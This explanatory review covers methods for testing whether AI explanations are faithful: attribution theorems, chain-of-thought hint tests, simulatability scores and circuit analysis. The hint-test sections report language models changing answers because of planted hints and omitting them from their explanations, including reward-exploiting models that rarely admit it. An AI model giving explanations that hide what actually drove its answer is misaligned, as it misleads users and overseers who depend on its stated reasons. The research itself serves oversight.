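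The theorem also doesn't rule out short explanations that are nearly right. An explanation that gets a single probability wrong by one part in a million is not completely faithful, and Suzuki and Wang leave limits on such explanations to future work. A short explanation isn't necessarily understandable either. The shortest program for a model could be a dense string that no programmer can follow, and it might take billions of steps to run. Suzuki and Wang use length only because an explanation too long to read can't be understood.

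### What an attribution reveals about a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a feature attribution can show how a model's output changes when one feature changes, which is a much smaller task than reproducing the whole model. For example, a refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether its classifier relies on a watermark in the corner of an X-ray.

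The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, properties that developers usually present as strengths. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline. In the three-factor loan example, the three Shapley values of 0.3 add up to the applicant's score of 0.9. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

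Consider three models that each score applicants for approval on income alone. The baseline is an income of 20,000, and the applicant earns 50,000.

| Model | Score at 20,000 | Score at 50,000 | Attribution to income | Effect of earning slightly more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | Score rises |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | Score falls |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | Score rises |

Model B's score peaks at an income of 45,000 and then declines. With only one feature, completeness determines the attribution, so every complete method must return +0.2 for both A and B. An applicant who sees that number can't tell whether a pay rise would help or hurt her. With model C she would see zero and might conclude that income made no difference. The attribution depends on the score at 20,000, which doesn't affect what happens just above 50,000.

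Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this by treating the reader as someone running a statistical test. She sees only the attributions and must choose between two descriptions of the model near the applicant, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". Her specificity is the probability that she keeps the first description when it is true, and her sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true. Each is measured on whichever model makes it lowest. A reader who tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both, and one who always rejects the first description gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. In both cases she is guessing, and the two values add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the attribution method is complete and linear, no rule for reading the attributions can raise this sum above 1.

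For any behaviour near the applicant and any number, the proof constructs a model that behaves that way there and whose attribution for the feature is that number. It does this by choosing suitable outputs further away. This requires a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks, and a baseline that lies partly outside the range of changes the reader cares about. If the reader already knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply and the attributions give the right answer. The construction uses sloping straight lines, whereas a bank's decision trees produce flat steps, but the income example works equally well with steps.

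Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is not limited to worst-case models. First, they take curves of the form axⁿ − x, draw a at random from a normal distribution, and compare the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. For suitable baselines centred on zero, the signs differ more than a quarter of the time. Second, they train ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, five of tables and three of images. They change one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and record whether raising or lowering it increases the output, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to it.

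SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. These three methods rely only on the model's behaviour near the input. No method clearly beat guessing on images, but each feature there was a single pixel, and few people need an explanation of one pixel's effect. The tabular results are therefore more relevant to a bank or a hospital, although they come from small networks and only five datasets.

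People do draw the conclusions that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. Model C shows why that doesn't follow. The Shapley values themselves are still right, since +0.2 is the correct share of the difference from the baseline for both A and B. The mistake is to read a share as a forecast. Shanklin and colleagues had this kind of mistake in mind when they asked for explanations to come with a definite claim.

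The remedy is to decide on a specific question, then run the model on altered inputs to answer it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. In their example, a tester asks whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs with random changes will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never give a false alarm. The same formula gives only five runs for a single feature, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. An applicant who asks only about her income therefore needs very few runs, but the bank has to do them for her.

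### Correlated features

Even a ranking that is right about today's model may be wrong about tomorrow's. Income and the ratio of debts to income tend to move together in lending data, so a bank could train two models that perform equally well, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on the ratio. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, define three properties that a ranking of features might have. It is faithful to a model if it follows that model's attributions, stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce, and complete if it leaves no ties. ("Complete" has a different meaning here from the one in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues.)

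They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if some of the models rank two features in opposite orders. A fixed ranking without ties must put one of the features first, which contradicts the models that put the other first. This is nearly obvious once stated, so its importance depends on how often models rank features in opposite orders. They won't if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the algorithm is built to favor one feature. Opposite rankings are most plausible when two features carry nearly the same information. Income and the debt ratio carry partly different information, so one of them might come first in almost every training run. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, which suggests the problem is common.

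Their numerical predictions deserve less trust. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, their basic formula implies that a model built from successive decision trees will use the favoured feature 5.26 times as often as the other. In their own experiments the ratio was 1.99 for the simplest trees and 1.30 for trees three levels deep, though they describe the formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. The three, who describe themselves as independent researchers, checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. This catches errors in the derivation but can't show that the assumptions are realistic. They also wrongly say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when SHAP has both.

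Whether instability is a defect depends on the reader. If the model that refused the applicant relied on income, income is the right answer for her, even if a retrained model would rely on the debt ratio. A supervisor who wants to know what drives refusals in general has more reason to want stability. For that purpose, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie when the average doesn't separate two features. The result describes the training procedure and may misdescribe the model that refused the applicant.

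### Three responses to the conflict

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the case for using models that people can read in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argued that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and its reader doesn't know where. For decisions such as bail or credit, she wanted institutions to choose models that need no separate explanation.

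Rudin called the commonly assumed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. One of her examples uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used. She also argued that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

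This argument is much weaker for text and images, and the bound Suzuki and Wang proved helps explain why. A readable model is its own completely faithful explanation. A short one must perform badly when the right answers are complex but predictable. For example, nobody has written a page of rules that translates French well. But for a single yes-or-no decision about a row of data, the bound rules nothing out, and for a long list of such decisions nobody can compute it. A lender therefore can't use the theorem to show that accuracy requires an opaque model. To show that, the lender would have to build a good readable model and measure the difference in accuracy.

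Correlated features are also a problem when people read the model directly. Caraker and colleagues note that Lasso, a method for fitting short linear formulas, keeps one feature from a correlated group and drops the rest. The formula shows exactly which feature the model uses, but Lasso may have picked that feature by chance during training.

Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the part of a model's behavior that matters for a task. The direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues propose are one way to do this. Rao likewise argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs. For example, an applicant who wants to know whether closing two accounts would reverse her refusal doesn't need to know how the model treats everyone else.

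However, someone has to think of the question first. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need explanations because they can't list in advance everything that might go wrong. The developers of the classifier for posts about religion would hardly have thought to test whether the word "Posting" affected its output, and they found out because the word appeared in LIME's explanation. Whoever chooses the questions also has some control over what people learn about the model. A bank worried about complaints of discrimination could explain the effect of income in great detail and never test the effect of neighbourhood.

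Different readers can be given different levels of detail. A loan applicant might get two reasons, the loan officer a chart and the engineer full access to the model. Each short version is incomplete, so the theorems still apply, but someone with the detailed version can check the short ones. For example, a supervisor could compare the reasons in a bank's letters with the model's behaviour on the same applications.

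For a large network, though, perhaps nobody understands the detailed version. The engineer has the weights, which are completely faithful, but they run to 16 billion bits, so she has to rely on summaries too. She can test a summary by running the model on chosen cases, but she will find only the errors those cases expose. The applicant is worse off, because she has the most at stake and the least detail, and she can't run the model to check what the bank tells her.

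## Testing what language models say about their own answers

Self-explanations take two main forms. A language model may work through the problem in writing before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or write a short justification for the user. Lay readers can follow both much more easily than a SHAP chart. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train models to write coherent and helpful text, and that models tend to agree with their users. A model trained this way will usually produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the computation behind the answer.

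Plausibility also depends on the reader. A lay person may accept a flawed explanation of a diagnosis because it uses technical terms, while a doctor would notice the flaw. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. A fluent explanation for mistakenly refusing a loan could therefore make a loan officer less likely to catch the mistake.

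Deletion tests are hard to apply to a language model's explanations of its own answers. A model may still call a film review favourable after a researcher has removed every favourable word, because it can rely on what it learned in training. Removing a comma can also change its answer. Even so, if a model gives the same answer without the words its explanation cites, the explanation is probably wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues partly concede this, but they go too far in concluding that deletion tests don't suit self-explanations. Researchers have also developed two tests that don't depend on deleting words.

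### The hint test

Suppose a model reads a loan file and recommends approval. A researcher adds a line saying that the branch manager thinks the bank should refuse, and runs the model again. The model now recommends refusal and writes that the applicant's debts are too high. The manager's opinion changed the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention it.

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model many questions, each first without a hint and then with one that points to a different answer. She keeps the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and counts how many of its explanations mention the hint.

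Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They attributed an answer to an expert, for instance, or arranged the worked examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought did not mention the cause. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied a similar test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. In a further experiment, models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of their chains of thought.

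Later results vary much more. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. They mentioned the hint at rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the models' working notes acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final texts. Young infers that the models recognize a hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. The keyword search can't establish that, because a model may mention a hint in its notes only to dismiss it or to check its answer against it. But the gap still matters to a user who sees only the final text.

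These percentages are rough because a person or, more often, another model has to judge whether a text mentions the hint. Young reports that three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On one kind of hint, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

### What a missing mention proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A short text can't include everything that affected an answer, so it may omit the hint and still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly. They ran the test on three small models with three kinds of hint: the opinion of a Stanford professor, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and black squares marking one option. In every setting, at least 80% of the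 explanations failed the test.

They then looked for signs that the failed explanations were connected to the answers. Replacing the chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. They also measured the direct and indirect effects of a hint separately. For the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the chain of thought that the model had written without it. For the indirect effect, they removed the hint from the question but inserted the chain of thought that the model had written with it. With the professor's hint, the inserted text raised the probability of the hinted answer for every model and dataset, although it didn't mention the professor.

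This is good evidence that a chain of thought can help produce an answer, rather than only justify it afterwards. It is much weaker evidence that the text tells readers what influenced the answer. In the loan example, the manager's opinion could lead the model to dwell on the applicant's debts, and the passage about debts could then lead it to refuse the loan. The text would affect the decision without telling the applicant about the manager's opinion. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a similar possibility, in which a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up through the reasoning without ever being mentioned.

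Zaman and Srivastava's other argument uses repeated sampling. They ran each model many times and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 explanations would mention the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, this chance was close to 90%, and they take the rise with more samples as a sign that single explanations are merely incomplete. But the chance of at least one mention must rise with the number of attempts. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would give 89%. A user normally reads one explanation, so the relevant figure for her would be 13%. With the other two hints, 16 attempts made little difference for these models, as one would expect if the models almost never mentioned those hints.

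Limited space also can't easily explain which hints models leave out. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time, even though mentioning a helpful hint takes no more space.

If the explanation doesn't mention the planted hint, that proves it left out something that changed the answer, provided the answer wouldn't have changed anyway from one run to the next. The rest of the explanation may still be true. For the applicant, the omission may be enough to matter, since the manager's opinion is the one thing she could have objected to. An explanation that does mention the hint doesn't prove much either, because it may omit everything else that affected the answer.

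Hint tests also cover only the influences that a researcher thought to plant, and they work only on models whose answers change in response to the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that the second limit will make the tests useless as models improve. They quote Anthropic's 2025 report on its testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model's "system card"), which stated that the company did not "currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The tests still worked on the open-weight models in Young's study, where hints changed the answer about 29% of the time. That figure assumes each question was run once without a hint and six times with hints, which fits the total number of runs.

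### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. Suppose a model reads an employee's profile, predicts that she will leave her job soon, and explains why. A second model sees the profile, the answer and another profile that differs slightly. It guesses how the first model will answer for the new profile, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then run the first model on the new profile to check the guesses.

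Their measure is normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30. Without explanations the predictor was wrong 30% of the time, and the explanations removed three tenths of those errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30, although it is a third as large. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they left accuracy unchanged, and a negative value means they lowered it.

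The experiment covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets concerned heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. Their altered cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoided impossible cases such as an executive on an entry-level salary. The seventh dataset contained generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results.

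Explanations helped for all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, as these examples from January 2026 illustrate:

| Model | Predictors' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

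Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. Topic mattered more than size, with an average NSG of 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the driving dilemmas, where one Gemma model scored −30.4%.

Short explanations written for users also helped the predictors more than full chains of thought, at least for the Qwen models, where the researchers could compare the two. The chains averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the predictors may have missed the relevant part of the longer text. Explanations of answers with high stated confidence raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for answers with low stated confidence. Yet the highly confident answers were correct less often (57.3%) than the least confident ones (67.8%).

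### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one from a model that had no access to how the answer was produced. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. The model's own explanation helped the predictor more in all five families.

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
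|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

One case shows why a model's own explanation helped predictors more than another model's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had joined recently, while Sonnet stressed her low pay and junior post for someone of her age and education. When her profile was changed to give her more years at the company and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 switched its answer and Sonnet didn't. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers to the altered profile when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they had the other model's.

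The table supports a weaker conclusion than Mayne and colleagues' claim that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Explanations by outsiders achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain from the models' own explanations, so most of what helped the predictors was not specific to the model. Part of the gain may come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change far too often. When the answer stayed the same, predictors without an explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor, and explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%. Any text that makes the first answer look well founded could have that effect.

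The remaining advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points is real but doesn't require introspection. A model that tends to give salary a lot of weight will do so both in its explanation and when it judges the next employee. The explanation would then reflect this habit without the model having observed anything about its computation. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models can observe their computation at all, since the same process generates both the prediction and the explanation.

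### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the next answer wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 5.8% to 8.8% for the commercial models they list. The label is a little too strong, because the definition includes cases where all five would have been wrong without the explanation too.

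In one striking case, a car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that a car should generally keep its course and not deliberately hit pedestrians, even those crossing illegally. When the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the pedestrians, who were now men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Either explanation would lead a reader to expect the car to continue in both versions.

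In an example closer to lending, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, citing mainly her job as an executive. Its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, but when the profile described a black, divorced woman with the same job, the model predicted that she earned less. Across all the income data, though, highly misleading explanations became more common with changes in education and occupation, but not with changes in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant facts and are not hiding prejudice, but an average across the data can't rule out discrimination in a particular case.

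Each model answered each question only once, so some apparent contradictions could be due to chance. The researchers checked this by running two models repeatedly. A perfect predictor that knew each model's most common answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured NSG was about 35% for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

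### What successful prediction leaves open

The predictors in these experiments are language models, and a person might gain more or less from the same explanations. Results also vary among the models. The two strongest predictors, tested on a smaller sample, had accuracies of 78% and 79% without explanations and gained only about 5 percentage points with them. The other three gained 11 or 12 points. The NSG was therefore just under a quarter for the two strongest predictors and about a third for the others.

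*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises a related problem. A model acting as predictor can bypass the explanation by answering the new question itself and assuming that the other model will agree. NSG partly corrects for this by subtracting the predictor's accuracy without the explanation. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also tells its predictor to forecast the other model's behaviour instead of solving the question.

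But subtracting the baseline can give a model a worse score because its behaviour has become more regular. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to behave as its explanations described, which should be an improvement. The training also raised the predictor's accuracy without explanations from 73.0% to 78.5%, which lowered NSG.

The main tasks had only two possible answers, so an explanation only had to push the predictor towards one of them. Mayne and colleagues also tried questions with three options, taken from a test of social stereotypes, and measured an NSG of 9.4% for one model and 2.9% for another. The subject matter may explain these low values, since NSG was also low on the driving dilemmas. Nobody has yet settled how to apply the measure to free text such as a letter or a summary. An explanation that honestly admits uncertainty also gets no credit under this measure. GPT-5.2 once wrote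 that it had picked an option arbitrarily, and checking that would require running the model many times.

The most serious limit of NSG is that an explanation can predict behaviour and still be wrong about its cause. In the earlier bank example, the model's scores depended on customers' age, but an explanation that they depended on email provider could still earn a high NSG. Testing on real records may make this error harder to detect, because few customers have an email provider that is unusual for their age. A positive NSG is good evidence that a self-explanation helps predict what the model will do, but researchers need evidence from inside the network to learn how the model arrived at its answer.

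### Explanations as arguments

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose asking whether self-explanations help people make better decisions and act on them. They suggest three uses: putting technical explanations such as attributions into plain language, supporting a human decision, and offering several points of view for a group to discuss. In a hospital, for instance, the model would set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor.

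Herrewijnen and colleagues' proposal contains a tension. They write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they also want people to treat self-explanations as arguments to examine, not as accounts of how the model reasoned. A doctor can check an argument about a patient against the patient's notes without needing to know whether the model relied on it. But an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the actual reasons for it, not just a good argument for refusing her. Auditing and debugging, which they also list as uses, require the actual reasons too.

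The paper contains no experiments. For the second use, it recommends comparing the accuracy, speed and workload of people who decide with and without a self-explanation.

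## Testing explanations of a network's internal computation

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every word, modifies it and passes it on, and the last layer gives a score to each possible next word. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. A developer who has the model's files can read and overwrite the activations, so she can test a mechanistic explanation by experiment. If she thinks one component makes a lending model refuse people with missed payments, she can disable that component and see whether the model still refuses them.

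### Disabling everything outside the circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly performs one task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied example, found in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The task is to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, Mary. The proposed circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from him, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

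To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences of the same form that mention three unrelated names. They used averages rather than zeros because later layers may rely on a head's usual output. The averages preserve the information that a name should come next, but not which name appeared twice. They then measured the margin, the model's raw score for Mary minus its raw score for John. The average margin was 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit alone, or 87% as much.

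A later benchmark, described by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, also subtracts whatever margin remains when everything is disabled:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything disabled) ÷ (full model − everything disabled)

Suppose the full model's margin is 4.0, the margin with every component disabled is 1.0, and the circuit alone reaches 3.1. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.1 − 1.0) ÷ (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.7. Dividing 3.1 by 4.0 would give a higher score, about 0.78, because it would include the margin of 1.0 that exists without the circuit.

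### Missing parts and unnecessary parts

Keeping only the circuit is much like the sufficiency test for rationales, which ranked factor A first in the loan example without revealing that B had the same effect. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network with two identical pathways, either of which can do the task alone. If each produces a margin of 3, a circuit with only the first pathway also has a margin of 3 and looks perfectly faithful. But if a researcher disables the first pathway in both the circuit and the full model, the circuit's margin drops to 0 while the model's stays at 3. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if no such gap appears, whichever set K of its components the researcher disables:

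incompleteness for K = |circuit without K − full model without K|

GPT-2 has backup components of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A simpler circuit without them came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the final circuit differed from it by 0.46, so measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed that anything was missing.

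The final circuit is not complete either. It has about 67 million subsets of heads, too many to check, so Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same function, and subsets built by a search that added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The first two methods found only small gaps. The search found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole margin, and nobody could say what the heads in the subsets it built had in common.

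A circuit is minimal if every component in it matters. If two pathways are identical, disabling one changes nothing while the other still works. To test a component, the researcher therefore has to look for a set of other components whose removal makes it matter. Every head in the circuit passed this test, though removing a few of them changed the margin by only about 1%.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. Since the model detects the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should cause an error. GPT-2 wrongly ranked John above Mary 23% of the time when the passage had an extra sentence about Mary, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. This supports the explanation, although the researchers concede that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

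### How the method of disabling changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the same circuit with variations in the procedure. Wang and colleagues had disabled whole heads, although they described the circuit in terms of connections between heads. Disabling connections instead gave a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing a head's output with its value on one other sentence, instead of an average, tended to lower the score. Across the variations, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

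A circuit's score also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has margins of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5 = 100%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues obtained substantially higher scores with the second, and also found large differences between sentences, so a circuit that matches the model on average may describe it badly in many individual cases.

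A tiny network built from a known program shows why there may be no single right score. The network reports what share of the letters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems irrelevant, but setting it to zero destroys the position information and makes the network fail. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is only correct relative to a particular way of disabling the rest of the network. Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation needs a definite claim before anyone can test it. For example, "these heads choose between the two names" and "these heads produce a name" are different claims, and testing them requires different replacements.

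A circuit's score also depends on the sentences used to test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a GPT-2 circuit that scored 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it and −0.62 on sentences with three people. This circuit was poor even on the original sentences, so the result is weak evidence of how well a good circuit would do on new kinds of sentences.

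MIB makes scores comparable by fixing these choices. Every input comes with a specified counterfactual, and the test replaces activations outside the circuit with those from the counterfactual. Each method proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. The benchmark calculates the faithfulness ratio at each size and measures how far the curve lies from 1, so 0 is the best result. The table compares random circuits with those from two versions of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection. One version substitutes an average activation, and the other uses the counterfactual.

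| Task and model | Random circuit | Found with averages | Found with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The methods clearly find something real, since they do far better than random circuits on every task. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that part of the advantage of counterfactuals comes from using the same replacement for the search and the test. They also trained a network to contain a known circuit and checked how well each method ranked that circuit's connections above the others. The best method scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Measuring the exact effect of each connection one at a time scored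 only 0.28, perhaps because the procedure is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on MIB did particularly well by combining several methods of finding circuits.

### Describing a single feature

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter but doesn't describe what they represent. To find out, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An SAE can have millions of features, far more than people can label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, published by the research group EleutherAI, uses language models to write descriptions of the features and score them.

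In the basic version of this scoring, one model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "mentions of missed payments". Another model is given only the description and some new passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

A vague description can score almost as well as a precise one. Suppose the feature responds only to missed payments. The test uses 50 passages that activate it and 50 random passages from the web, one of which is about loans. The description "text about loans" gets 99 right, and the precise description gets all 100. If the 50 inactive passages instead come from the files of borrowers who always paid on time, "text about loans" gets only 50 right. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a description is precise unless the inactive passages resemble the active ones.

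The precise description is incomplete too, because it covers only when the feature is active. The feature might raise the chance of a refusal, lower it or have no effect. To find out, an engineer has to change the feature and run the model.

MIB includes a test of this kind. Suppose a researcher believes that certain features of a model hold the carried 1 when it adds 17 and 25. Nothing carries in 30 + 47, so copying the features' values from that sum into the first one should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. Mueller and colleagues compared raw neurons, SAE features, and directions that a method called distributed alignment search (DAS) learns from the hypothesis itself. These are averages across the network's layers:

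| What the features should hold | Model | Raw neurons | SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to an easy science question | Gemma 2 2B | 82% | 70% | 88% |
| Answer to an easy science question | Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 74% | 88% |
| Carried digit in addition | Gemma 2 2B | 33% | 32% | 31% |
| Carried digit in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 38% | 54% |

SAE features did no better than raw neurons in any of these cases, although they are meant to be more meaningful units. The low figures for addition are harder to interpret, because the features may be wrong or the models may add without carrying digits the way people do. DAS usually performs best, but it needs a hypothesis to learn from, so a developer can't use it to discover a concept she hadn't thought of.

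### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs neither a hypothesis nor a dictionary of features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's introduction to the method, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that training relies on reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is no known correct description to compare against.

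Accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but the text can do that even if it is false. Because the two models train together, they could develop a private code. If the first model always wrote "a mortgage in Ohio" for activations about refused loans, the second could learn to rebuild those activations even though no file mentioned Ohio.

False details are common enough to be a recognized problem. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the original NLAs, trained on three Claude models, made verifiably false claims about the input text, and that further training didn't reduce the rate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) reports that during training, NLA descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more details that the context didn't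 support. An auditor who judged the descriptions only by their usefulness would have missed the increase in unsupported details.

Chen traces part of the problem to the reward, which depends only on the best guess at the activation. "Incomes are all average" and "incomes are either very high or very low" can imply the same mean, so a reward based on the mean would score them equally. Chen instead rewards a description for fitting the whole range of activations compatible with it. In tests on three families of open models, this change kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

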